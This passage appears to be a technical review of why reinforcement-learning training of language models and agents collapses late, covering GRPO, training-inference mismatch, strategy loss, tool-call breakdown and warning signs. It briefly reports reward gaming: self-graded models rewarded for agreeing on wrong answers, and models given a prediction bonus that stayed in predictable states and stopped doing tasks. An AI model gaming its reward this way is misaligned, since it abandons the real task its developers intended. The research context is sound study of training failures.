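Correcting the reward may not be enough either, if its effects have already entered other training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. During training, the habit also spread to responses without the personality, and some of the model's outputs became training examples for later models. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found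 the cause, and the model mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

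## Late collapse in language models trained by reinforcement learning

A program can check some answers exactly, such as the number that solves a mathematics problem. Training a language model on such checks avoids most of the trouble with learned reward models, but the language model can still get much worse late in training. This training usually uses no critic or replay buffer, so overestimated values and old data are unlikely causes.

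### Learning from groups of answers

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The advantage of answer $i$ compares its reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

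If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO then updates the model with PPO's clipped objective, treating each token as an action.

When all the answers in a group receive the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that fails every attempt therefore can't recover through the reward.

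### Small differences in long answers

Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another. Both programs use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round the results, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. This difference is called the training-inference mismatch. The update treats each answer as if the training program had generated it, although the answer was sampled from the other program's slightly different probabilities.

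An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so differences between the two systems' token probabilities compound. The table shows how far apart their probabilities for a whole answer can get.

| Length in tokens | Ratio if every token is off by 0.1% in the same direction | Typical ratio if each token has a random error of about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 4,000 | 54 | 1.9 |
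| 8,000 | 2,970 | 2.4 |

Random errors partly cancel, so they do much less damage than errors that all point the same way.

The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each update by the ratio of the training probability to the generation probability. A few huge ratios could dominate a batch, so developers cap the ratios or discard data whose ratios exceed a limit. Either choice brings back some of the error that the correction is meant to remove.

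Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 13,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy collapsed around step 300, and the mismatch surged at the same time. Capping the ratio for each token prevented the collapse. Most of the other corrections they tried only delayed it and left the model worse than it was with no correction.

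They also prove a limit on how far the mismatch can push the gradient from its correct value:

$$\lVert g_{\text{actual}} - g \rVert \leq 2B\Delta T^2.$$

Here $T$ is the length of the answer, $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two systems' distributions for a single token, and $B$ is the limit on the size of a token's gradient. The error limit grows with the square of the length because each token adds its own error and also follows text that may already have drifted. Around step 100, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, which raises the error limit by a factor of 9 to 16. The real error may be far below this limit, but the jump in length came about 200 steps before the collapse.

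### A learning-rate cut at the right time

The mismatch grew during this run, though it should have stayed about the same size if it were only rounding noise. The gradient also grew, although its useful part normally shrinks as a model masters its training problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training moved the weights into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects, but they leave the question open.

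Their analysis explains why a lower learning rate should help when gradients are noisy. For a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, and ignoring any consistent bias, the expected improvement is at least

$$\eta S - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}(S + V),$$

where $S$ is the squared size of the true gradient, $V$ is the variance of the noise, and $L$ limits the curvature. Halving $\eta$ halves the first term but quarters the second.

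A constant learning rate of $10^{-7}$ instead of $10^{-6}$ suppressed the mismatch, but such a low rate makes early training needlessly slow, since larger steps are safe at that stage. The team therefore lowered the rate during training, on a schedule based on when answer length jumped. They multiplied the step at which the jump occurred by about 1.8 and halved the learning rate each time that many steps had passed, until it reached a tenth of its starting value.

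In the 4-billion-parameter model, the jump came near step 110. Halving the rate every 204 steps stabilized training, with only one cut before the point where the original run had failed. An interval of 125 steps also worked, but 250 only delayed the collapse. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the jump came at step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best. The factor of 1.8 comes from these two closely related models, so it may not suit others.

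When the team trained on only a quarter of the problems, the model saw each one more often, but the collapse came slightly later than with the full set. The number of passes through the data would therefore have been a poor guide for timing the cuts.

### Precision, the objective or routing?

Rounding creates the initial mismatch, but in Zhang and colleagues' setup, finer rounding was not enough to stop it from growing. Many developers train in BF16, a 16-bit number format that covers a wide range of sizes but keeps few digits. In 2025, Qi and colleagues proposed switching to FP16, which uses the same amount of memory and distinguishes numbers about eight times more finely within its narrower range. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, training collapsed much as before, and the same schedule of cuts stabilized it.

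Dong and colleagues trace the growth to the training objective, using a model with 30 billion parameters. The mismatch changes how much each token counts, which adds a hidden term to the objective of approximately

$$\Delta J \simeq \sum_{i,t} \text{Cov}\left(X_{i,t},\ \frac{1}{\rho_{i,t}}\right).$$

$X_{i,t}$ is what token $t$ of answer $i$ would normally contribute, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's training probability divided by its generation probability. Training can increase this term by making the two probabilities differ in a particular pattern, so the optimizer itself may widen the mismatch.

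Two of their results support this account. Capping the ratios made the mismatch grow more slowly, even though a cap does not make the two systems' calculations agree. Clipping more tokens made it grow faster, although even the strongest setting clipped only about 0.35% of tokens at step 400. A related method that clips whole answers had a clipping rate of 8.5% at the same step, yet its mismatch did not grow abnormally. Treating tokens in the same answer differently therefore seems to matter more than how much the method clips. However, the comparison is indirect because the two methods also compute their ratios differently.

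The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small networks, called experts. If two experts have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and the effect on the output may be much larger than the rounding error. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, list routing inconsistencies as a separate category of fault in large training runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. They warn that faults in such runs may appear only after long training. Their list doesn't show how often routing causes a collapse. Routing can't explain the failure of Qwen3-4B-Base, which has no experts.

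### Falling entropy and lost strategies

The entropy of a language model's next-token probabilities is an imperfect measure of how many useful strategies the model has left. Entropy can fall for harmless reasons, such as the model settling on standard phrasing. It can also stay high when the model solves every problem the same way but varies the wording of its answers.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy by how answers affect one another during training. If an update trains on answer $j$ with advantage $A_j$, the log-probability of answer $i$ changes by about

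$$\eta A_j K_{ij}, \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla\log\pi(\tau_i)^\top\, \nabla\log\pi(\tau_j),$$

where $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ are the two answers. Roughly, two answers use the same strategy if training on either makes the other more likely and both respond in nearly the same way to training on any other answer. The definition ignores what the answers mean, but it matched recognizable methods fairly well. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, answers that used the same solution method reinforced each other much more than answers that used different methods.

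The team trained Qwen and Phi models with five recipes: GRPO, two variants of it, and two versions with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Accuracy on AIME 2026, a difficult mathematics competition, eventually collapsed under all five.

Huang, Xu and Li explain the collapse with two theorems. Under certain conditions, training concentrates nearly all the probability for a question on one strategy while accuracy remains above zero. But good accuracy across many different questions requires a minimum number of usable strategies. Training eventually leaves fewer than that, and accuracy falls.

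The second step is less convincing than the first. A model that always used one sound method on each question could still answer correctly. The minimum also contains an unspecified constant, and the team estimates as few as four strategies per question, so a drop from four to one may not fall below the minimum. The theory does allow for an exception the team observed on GPQA, a science test with four choices per question. Losing strategies need not cause a collapse there, because the same few answers are correct for many questions.

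A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't reliably preserve several strategies. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, one that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 80% of the time. If training maximizes the success rate minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best policy uses the better method 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1 and more than 99.99% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.01. A stronger penalty keeps both methods in use but limits improvement.

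### Training several strategies at once

Huang, Xu and Li propose a remedy called Mesh Learning. Before training, another language model writes four short descriptions of possible methods for each question, without solving it. The trained model then attempts the question with each description. A penalty keeps the methods growing at similar rates:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(U \,\Vert\, \text{softmax}(z - z^{\text{ref}})\right).$$

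$U$ gives all the methods equal weight. For each method, $z$ is the average log-probability of its correct answers under the current model, and $z^{\text{ref}}$ is the same average under the original model. If every method becomes more likely by the same factor, the penalty stays the same, so the model can still improve. At test time, the model has to propose its own method.

The table compares Mesh Learning's accuracy with the best result from the standard recipes. The team tried all five recipes on the Qwen models, but the Phi comparison includes only two.

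| Model | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10.0% → 13.3% | 13.3% → 16.7% | 71.8% → 73.4% | 34.3% → 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% → 56.7% | 43.3% → 48.3% | 84.3% → 86.8% | 45.8% → 47.9% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 25.0% → 33.3% | 24.1% → 30.8% | 79.9% → 83.2% | 23.0% → 34.5% |

On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.7% to 36.3% for Phi. The standard recipes improved little or not at all when given the same method descriptions, so the gains depend on the balancing penalty.

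These scores don't directly measure protection against collapse. The standard recipes scored far above the untrained Qwen models in the table, so their scores evidently don't come from collapsed models. The training curves are better evidence, because accuracy under Mesh Learning stayed high while several standard runs collapsed. AIME also has only 30 problems, so the largest gain, 13.4 points over four attempts per problem, amounts to 16 more correct answers out of 120.

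With 128 attempts per problem, Mesh Learning's lead on AIME 2026 grew to 32.6 points for Qwen3-4B, as one would expect if the model had kept strategies it used only occasionally.

### When the best answer becomes rare

Training can also make a model less likely to produce a best possible answer while its average reward rises. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this coverage collapse. They measure coverage by the average number of attempts the model needs to produce such an answer, so a lower number is better.

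Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1, 10% of the time. It gives a slightly worse answer, worth 0.9, 70% of the time, and a worthless one 20% of the time. The average reward $J$ is 0.73. If the model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, a gradient step changes the score of answer $y$ by

$$\alpha\,\pi(y)\,(r(y) - J),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $r(y)$ is its reward. The factor $\pi(y)$ favours answers that are already common. With $\alpha = 1$, the second-best answer's score rises by 0.119 and the best answer's by only 0.027. After one step, the average reward is up to 0.76, but the probability of the best answer is down to 9.7%.

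In this example the loss is small, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that it can be enormous. They construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to find the best answer. On the way to a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible reward, the number of attempts needed grows to

$$\exp\left(\Theta\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right)\right).$$

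Reducing $\varepsilon$ to a quarter roughly doubles the exponent. Once the best answer is that rare, the model has almost nothing to learn from, and training needs exponentially many steps to recover. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is also too weak to stop the best answer from losing probability early in training.

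Their remedy is to use a strong KL penalty but regularly reset its reference to the latest policy. If each stage between resets finds its exact optimum, it multiplies the probability of every answer $y$ by $e^{\eta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward and $\eta$ sets how far a stage can move from its reference, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The multiplier does not depend on how common an answer is, so the probability of the best answer never falls. In the example, one stage with $\eta = 1$ raises it from 10% to 12.4%.

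The team proves that a version of PPO with resets needs a number of steps that grows only polynomially as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The proof covers models that learn a simple layer on top of fixed features, not full language models. Resetting may also be risky, because if the policy has already got worse, a reset makes that worse policy the new reference, and the penalty no longer pulls the model back towards the earlier one.

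### Broken tool calls

A tool call must follow a strict format, in which control tokens mark where the command begins and where the model's turn ends. If the model misplaces these tokens, even a sensible command won't run.

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small Qwen models on 300 tasks that required several tool calls. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's reward dropped suddenly, while its KL divergence rose sharply and stayed high. At first, stray control tokens appeared in its ordinary text. Later, most of its outputs contained little more than a marker that opens a tool call and another that ends the turn. Its average score fell from 3.5% before training to zero. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

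The damage to the first model was mostly specific to the tool-call format used in training, and much of its ability survived. On a separate benchmark, it scored zero with that format, while the untrained version scored 31.6%. With an unfamiliar format, it scored 24.75%, close to the untrained version's 26%. The test doesn't show whether the model could still handle tasks with several steps, because both versions scored zero on those in the unfamiliar format.

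Mixing reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct solutions to failed tasks prevented the collapse and raised the two models' scores to 20% and 23.25%. Adding written reflections on the models' attempts changed these scores to 25.75% and 19.5%. But these methods made the 1.5-billion-parameter model more dependent on its training format. In the unfamiliar format, it scored only 8.75% without reflections and 12% with them. Supervised training only at the start was less reliable, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better at first but still ended at zero.

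### Models that grade themselves

Some methods train models without an answer key. The model answers a question many times, and the method rewards whichever answer is most common. This can work while the most common answer is usually right, but the model can also get a high reward by giving the same wrong answer repeatedly.

In *M-GRPO*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in this way on mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 61.5% to 79.2%, then fell to 47.5% by the end of training. Using more answers per question slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The training reward eventually crashed too. Agreement on wrong answers doesn't explain this crash by itself, because such agreement would have kept the reward high.

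M-GRPO adds votes from a second copy of the model that changes slowly. After each update, the copy's weights $\theta_{\text{slow}}$ move a little towards the current weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{slow}} + (1-m)\,\theta.$$

With $m = 0.99$, the copy closes half of any gap with the main model in about 70 updates. It supplies a quarter of the answers in each vote, so a sudden change in the main model has less influence on the reward. M-GRPO can also discard answers with unusually low entropy. On MATH-500, the final model scored 79.7% without this filter and 79.75% with it, about the same as the best checkpoint of the original method. On this benchmark, M-GRPO therefore mainly removed the need to pick a checkpoint before accuracy fell. The slow copy can still pick up a lasting error that develops gradually in the main model.

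### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

In Tai, Zhang and colleagues' *Long-MDR* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model learned to research questions with text and images, using up to 75 rounds of tool calls. Late in training, its entropy dropped sharply while its reward levelled off, and it increasingly repeated the same kinds of search.

The rescue procedure starts only when the average entropy has dropped by a set amount and the average score has stayed flat over several checks. It requires both signs because entropy should fall as a model becomes confident in methods that work. The procedure restores the weights and the optimizer's averages from a checkpoint before the drop, then resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Tai and colleagues returned to step 20, set the entropy bonus to 0.005 and cut the learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$.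 Entropy eventually recovered, KL divergence grew more slowly, and validation scores rose above those of the original continuation.

The checkpoint, the entropy bonus and the learning rate all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. The number of tool calls allowed in a test also has a large effect. The final model scored 42.3% on one benchmark with 75 rounds of tool calls and 35.7% with 50. The run lasted only 25 steps, although collecting the 512 attempts for one step took up to 36 minutes.

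### A simple recipe that did not collapse

*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained two models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, for 4,380 and 3,440 steps without collapse. Both runs used GRPO with fixed settings and no KL penalty, entropy bonus or reference resets. The only special measure was a looser upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability more easily. Average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9% for the first model and from 56.7% to 64.3% for the second.

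JustRL used the same learning rate and clipping limits as the run in *Beyond Precision* that failed around step 300, but other settings differed.

| | Collapsed run | JustRL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | base model, 4 billion parameters | models already trained to reason, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Answers per step | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Updates per step | 1 | 4 |
| Answers per update | 1,024 | 512 |
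| Average answer length | rose from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000–4,000 | fell from about 8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 (first model) |

JustRL's starting models are a more plausible explanation for its stability than its larger batches. They could already write long solutions, while the answers of the other run's base model suddenly tripled in length during training. Batch size doesn't obviously explain the difference, because each JustRL update used fewer answers. JustRL's longer run made about 17,500 updates, compared with about 300 before the other run collapsed. Its answers were also longer throughout, so long answers don't inevitably cause a collapse. The two studies differ in too many ways to confirm that the starting models made the difference, and He and colleagues say they can't isolate what made their recipe stable.

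They also tried two common additions, each in a run of more than 3,000 steps. With a penalty on very long answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of reaching 55%. With a more lenient answer checker as well, it levelled off at 45%. In both runs, entropy fell to about half its usual level, but accuracy did not collapse. Low entropy can therefore limit a model's accuracy for a long time without causing it to collapse.

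### Had the models converged?

Most of these failures don't clearly meet the definition of late-onset collapse. The run in *Beyond Precision* was still improving quickly when it failed, and Zhang and colleagues say such collapses happen before convergence. Huang, Xu and Li report abrupt drops after a period of successful training but don't define or measure a plateau. The tool-using models had little skill to lose. The self-grading model lost a substantial skill, but the published scores don't show how long it had held its best performance.

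Coverage collapse and the entropy drop in Long-MDR explain a plateau but not a later fall. Among language models, the hint-writing model and the model trained to give shorter answers are better examples of a fall after a plateau.

Training-inference mismatch could still cause a converged model's performance to fall late in training. On a plateau, the true gradient is small, so the same amount of noise makes up a larger share of each update. JustRL doesn't test this, since its models improved throughout training.

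## Warning signs and tests of the cause

An agent's score may drop only after the damage has been building for a while. Other measurements, such as the policy's entropy, the size of its updates or the critic's estimates, can change sooner. A useful warning sign changes early enough for someone to act and does not change in the same way in healthy runs. Studies often show that a measurement changed before a collapse, but fewer check whether it also changes in healthy runs.

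### An attacker that became overconfident

In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained agents to attack simulated computer networks. An agent starts on one machine and earns reward for taking over others, using actions such as probing a machine or logging in with stolen credentials. In one experiment, a PPO agent attacked a network of 500 machines for 50 episodes.

The team recorded the policy's entropy and its logit margin, which is the gap between the scores of its two highest-rated actions. A margin of $m$ makes the top action $e^m$ times as likely as the runner-up, which is about 20 times as likely at a margin of 3 and about 1,100 times at a margin of 7.

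For the first 18 episodes, entropy was high, the margin was near zero and reward improved. Between about episodes 19 and 25, entropy dropped almost to zero and the margin jumped, while reward kept improving. Reward then fell and did not recover. From episode 28 to the end, the agent's most likely action was always to connect to a service that stores program code.

Entropy and the logit margin therefore gave a warning that reward did not. But the run was short and had no long plateau, and Goel and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used for this experiment. They also did not train a second copy of the agent while keeping its entropy high, so the order of events is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it. Entropy normally falls as an agent learns which actions work, and the JustRL models with reduced entropy kept their accuracy for thousands of steps.

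In another experiment in the study, a warning sign appeared without a collapse. A Q-learning agent attacked a network of 12 machines, and the researchers twice disabled its preferred attack. After the first change, the gap between its value estimates and their bootstrapped targets grew about sevenfold. Reward dipped only briefly, because the agent found other attacks. An alarm based on that gap would have gone off while the agent was adapting successfully.

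### Extreme ratios after tool calls

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a problem in long training runs of language models that use tools. The most extreme probability ratios grew while average loss, reward, entropy and KL divergence looked stable. This growth occurred only in text that the model wrote after a tool call.

For each token, the company computed the absolute log-ratio

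$$|r_t| = \left|\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right|,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy. A value of 0.1 means that the two probabilities differ by about 10%, and a value of 1 means that they differ by a factor of 2.7. The company then tracked the 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of tokens exceed, separately for text-only situations and for those after a tool call.

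An example shows why the separation matters. Suppose every token starts with a value of 0.05, 10% of tokens follow a tool call, and 6% of the tokens after tool calls then rise to 1. Only 0.6% of all tokens have changed, so the overall average rises from 0.050 to 0.056 and the overall 95th percentile stays at 0.05. Among tokens after tool calls, the 95th percentile jumps to 1, but it would have stayed at 0.05 if only 4% of them had changed.

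Microsoft attributes the growth to tool use. A tool can return an error message or a document unlike anything the model would have written, and the reference policy may then give very low probability to what the trained model writes next. The variance of the gradient grows with the average squared ratio, so a few such tokens can dominate an update. As training includes more tool use, more updates come from these situations.

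In a small reproduction, the extreme values grew steadily after tool calls but stayed stable or shrank in text-only situations. The whole upper end of the distribution grew, so the result did not depend on choosing the 95th percentile. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth, which supports the explanation, although the restriction also changed the task.

The company used effective sample size as a supporting measure. If sample $i$ has weight $w_i$, usually its probability ratio, the effective sample size is

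$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 100 answers of equal weight, the effective sample size is 100. If one answer has a weight of 50 and the others have a weight of 1, it drops to 8.5, so the update is about as noisy as one based on eight or nine equally weighted answers. Microsoft warns against reading much into the absolute value, because it depends on the batch structure and how many steps the calculation covers.

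The company's main claim is only that extreme ratios grow after tool calls and are suppressed when tool outputs are constrained. It does not claim that a particular threshold or effect size applies generally, and it describes its experiments as short and small. The published figures do not include a later fall in performance, so they can't show how much warning the ratios give.

### What the ratios can and cannot reveal

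*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that effective sample size falls first. It covers asynchronous training, in which one set of machines generates answers with slightly old weights while another keeps updating the model. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems using answers from policies up to ten updates old, its effective sample size declined and then collapsed. After that, the KL divergence between the generating and training policies rose sharply, and both reward and accuracy on held-out problems dropped sharply.

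The team's remedy multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the effective sample size to its normal level. If the effective sample size falls to a quarter of normal, the learning rate halves. With this remedy, training stayed stable with answers up to 128 updates old. The remedy also changes how the method computes advantages, so its success does not isolate the effect of the learning rate.

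An extreme ratio can come from old weights or from numerical differences between two programs. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by recomputing each token's probability in the training program with the weights that generated it:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q} = \log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}} + \log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}.$$

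Here $q$ is the probability from the generating program, and $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_\theta$ are the training program's probabilities with the old and current weights. The first term on the right measures how far training has moved the policy, and the second measures the numerical difference between the two programs.

In runs of 40 steps, the numerical difference stayed roughly constant, while errors from old weights fed into later updates and grew. The right remedy depended on the source. A correction called score centering, which subtracts the generating policy's average gradient direction at each token, gave 46.5% accuracy when the generating program used low-precision numbers, matching training without any added mismatch. When the generating program used old weights, score centering gave only 12.2% alone and 32.0% combined with importance sampling.

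A numerical difference that stays constant over 40 steps may still change later. In *Beyond Precision*, the mismatch grew over about 300 steps even though the generating program used current weights.

KL divergence can also miss a collapse when it is measured on text from the old policy, as Li and colleagues found. A likely reason is that the current policy can still assign probabilities similar to the old one's on that text while generating very different text of its own.

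### Collapses that offline measurements missed

Some collapses leave no reliable trace in any of the usual measurements. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* trained networks, called world models, to predict what happens in LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land softly. The training data came from 872 flights by human pilots. A planner used each world model to predict the results of hundreds of possible action sequences, each 25 steps long. It carried out the first action of the best sequence and then planned again.

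Training changed only the world model, and the human flights stayed the same. The study saved a checkpoint every five epochs and tested the planner with each checkpoint on 20 landings. Five of eight runs with identical code collapsed. In another run with the same setup, the planner's average return levelled off from about epoch 260 to epoch 320, peaked at 153, and collapsed after epoch 380.

Validation loss, the world model's error on human flights left out of training, kept falling during these collapses. In one comparison, the run with the worst late validation loss had by far the best landings. A version of the study's planner test on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, used the same eight seeds and produced no collapses.

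The researchers then looked for a better warning sign. They summarized each of 27 measurements in four ways, such as its trend or its largest drop, to get 108 candidates. Across 17 runs, none had a stronger link to collapse than chance could produce among that many candidates. The best one had an absolute correlation of 0.82, but its correlations were close to zero on 12 new runs.

The researchers also used the 19 runs then available to set a rule based on their own measure of how well observations reveal the reward. On 13 later runs, the rule caught two collapses, missed seven and raised one false alarm. In earlier versions of the study, they had claimed that this measure could predict performance, partly because it rose and fell with performance in a single run. They withdrew the claim after testing more runs.

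The measurements probably failed because they all used states from the human flights or short predictions starting from them. The planner chooses its own actions for hundreds of steps, so it can reach situations where the world model is wrong, and finding those errors requires letting it fly. The study shows that an improving validation loss is not evidence that an agent is safe. Because the planner's model was trained on fixed data, the study does not show whether warning signs are equally unreliable for agents that collect new data.

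### Why a sign of collapse may not predict it

A measurement that changes in every collapse can still be a poor predictor, because it may change just as often in healthy runs or only when it is too late. Dormant units are one example. In the experiments of Bu and colleagues, some HalfCheetah critics kept learning with more than three quarters of their units dormant. The share of dormant units at step 15,000 was no better than guessing at predicting which Walker2d and Ant critics would diverge by step 80,000.

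Early growth in the critic's value estimates, measured between steps 5,000 and 15,000, predicted divergence much better. In pairs of critics where only one later diverged, that critic's estimates had grown faster 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on Ant. A fall in feature rank predicted divergence about as well on Walker2d, but in runs with more frequent measurements, the fall usually began slightly after the value estimates started to climb.

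No fixed value estimate separated the critics that diverged from those that did not. Of the 33 Walker2d critics that had not diverged by the end, 18 had estimates at least as high as the lowest estimate at which another critic diverged. With TD3 instead of SAC, early growth predicted divergence no better than guessing. Even with SAC, it predicted divergence of the critic, which is not the same as a loss of skill.

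Some warning signs appear only shortly before collapse. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) tracked how closely successive gradients pointed in the same direction. At high learning rates, they stayed aligned through much of training. But near the boundary between stable and unstable settings, runs that later collapsed could at first look like stable ones, and their gradients became more aligned only shortly before they collapsed.

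In a fair test, researchers fix the warning rule before looking at new runs. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, did this with language models that performed simulated household tasks and earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Many learned to stay in predictable situations and stopped completing tasks. Wang used four collapsed runs to set a rule that required falling entropy, predictions that were at least 95% accurate, and episodes that lasted at least 95% of the maximum length.

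The rule detected three new collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. These results are encouraging but come from few runs. If only one run in 20 collapsed, a false alarm rate of one in 11 would produce nearly two false alarms for every real collapse. The rule also describes only one kind of failure, so there is no reason to expect it to detect others.

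*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before reward visibly drops. It suggests acting when entropy per token stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, as a starting point to adjust for each setup. A single entropy limit could not suit every agent, because the maximum entropy rises with the number of possible actions, from 1.39 with four to 2.89 with 18.

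The guide also describes a testing problem that looks like a collapse. If the training and test programs format prompts differently, the training reward can rise while test scores fall. This mismatch produces many formatting errors in testing and none in training. Checking for it takes much less work than investigating the network.

### Tests for each mechanism

A warning sign can suggest a cause, but confirming the cause usually requires changing something and seeing whether the collapse still happens. The table pairs each mechanism with a measurement to watch and a test. Alarm thresholds must be based on healthy and collapsed runs of the same system.

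| Mechanism | Possible early sign | Usual blind spot | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged features or lost plasticity | Pre-activations grow and feature rank falls | The score can stay high while features deteriorate, and some healthy networks have many dormant units | Fit random targets with the checkpoint and with a fresh network, then protect the features in a new run |
| Oversized update steps | KL divergence per update rises, or $\sigma$ shrinks | The learning rate looks normal, and averages hide a few large changes | Cut the learning rate and train for longer |
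| Forgotten failures | Failures become rare in the training data, and known mistakes become more likely | Ordinary tests seldom include dangerous situations | Restore old failures to the data |
| Value overestimation | Predicted returns rise above obtained returns | Small errors can change which action looks best without large growth | Compare predicted with obtained returns, then reduce the bias in the targets |
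| Reward model drift | Training reward and an independent score move apart | The training reward keeps rising | Rescore old and new outputs with fresh human judgement |
| Training-inference mismatch | Extreme ratios grow and effective sample size falls | Average KL divergence can look stable | Recompute probabilities in one software system, then generate new answers with it too |
| Too little exploration | Entropy falls and the logit margin rises | The same changes occur in successful learning | Restore entropy or $\sigma$ without changing anything else |

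Some of these tests only show that a fault exists. For example, recomputing probabilities reveals a numerical mismatch but does not remove it, because a separate program still generated the answers. Using the same program for generation and training shows whether the collapse happens without the mismatch.

To test for reward model drift, human judges should compare outputs from several checkpoints in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced each one. If they prefer the outputs from the plateau but the reward model scores the later ones higher, the reward was pushing the policy in the wrong direction. If the judges and the reward model both rate the later outputs lower, the cause is probably something else.

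### A diagnosis from a plateau checkpoint

The most direct way to compare explanations is to restart training from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. Suppose a simulated robot trained with a critic and a replay buffer performs well from update 300,000 to update 500,000, and then its performance collapses. Its operators have a checkpoint from update 400,000 that includes the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the replay buffer.

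The researchers first restart eight copies of the agent with unchanged settings but different random seeds. Suppose six collapse by update 600,000, which makes the collapse repeatable enough to study. If none had collapsed, the original collapse might have depended on an unlucky series of events, or the restart might have changed something important.

The operators also run a copy with the learning rate set to zero, to rule out a change in the environment or the test. They then start four more groups of eight copies and change one factor in each group.

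| Change | If most copies keep performing well | If most copies still collapse |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the learning rate, for five times as many updates | Large steps probably contribute | The damage builds up even with small steps, or the steps are still too large |
| Old failures in 1% of the training data | Missing failures probably contribute | The agent lacks something other than failure data, or 1% is too little |
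| Value targets from the lower of two critics | Overestimation probably contributes | Another fault is at work, or the targets are still too high |
| A fresh network trained to copy the checkpoint's policy and values | Damage inside the old network probably contributes | The data or the algorithm can cause the collapse without that damage |

The first row includes longer training because a lower learning rate may only delay a collapse. The operators should also check that each change did what they intended. If the copies with two critics collapse, the operators can compare predicted with obtained returns to see whether the estimates were still too high. If they were, the test is inconclusive, but if the estimates were accurate, overestimation is an unlikely cause.

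More than one change may prevent the collapse. For example, large update steps might damage the policy's behaviour near danger, and a lack of failures in the training data might keep the agent from correcting it. Removing either cause could then be enough. Restarting training from several checkpoints helps establish the order of events. If adding failures back to the data prevents collapse in runs restarted from update 400,000 but not in runs restarted from update 480,000, the agent changed between those updates in a way that failure data alone cannot repair.

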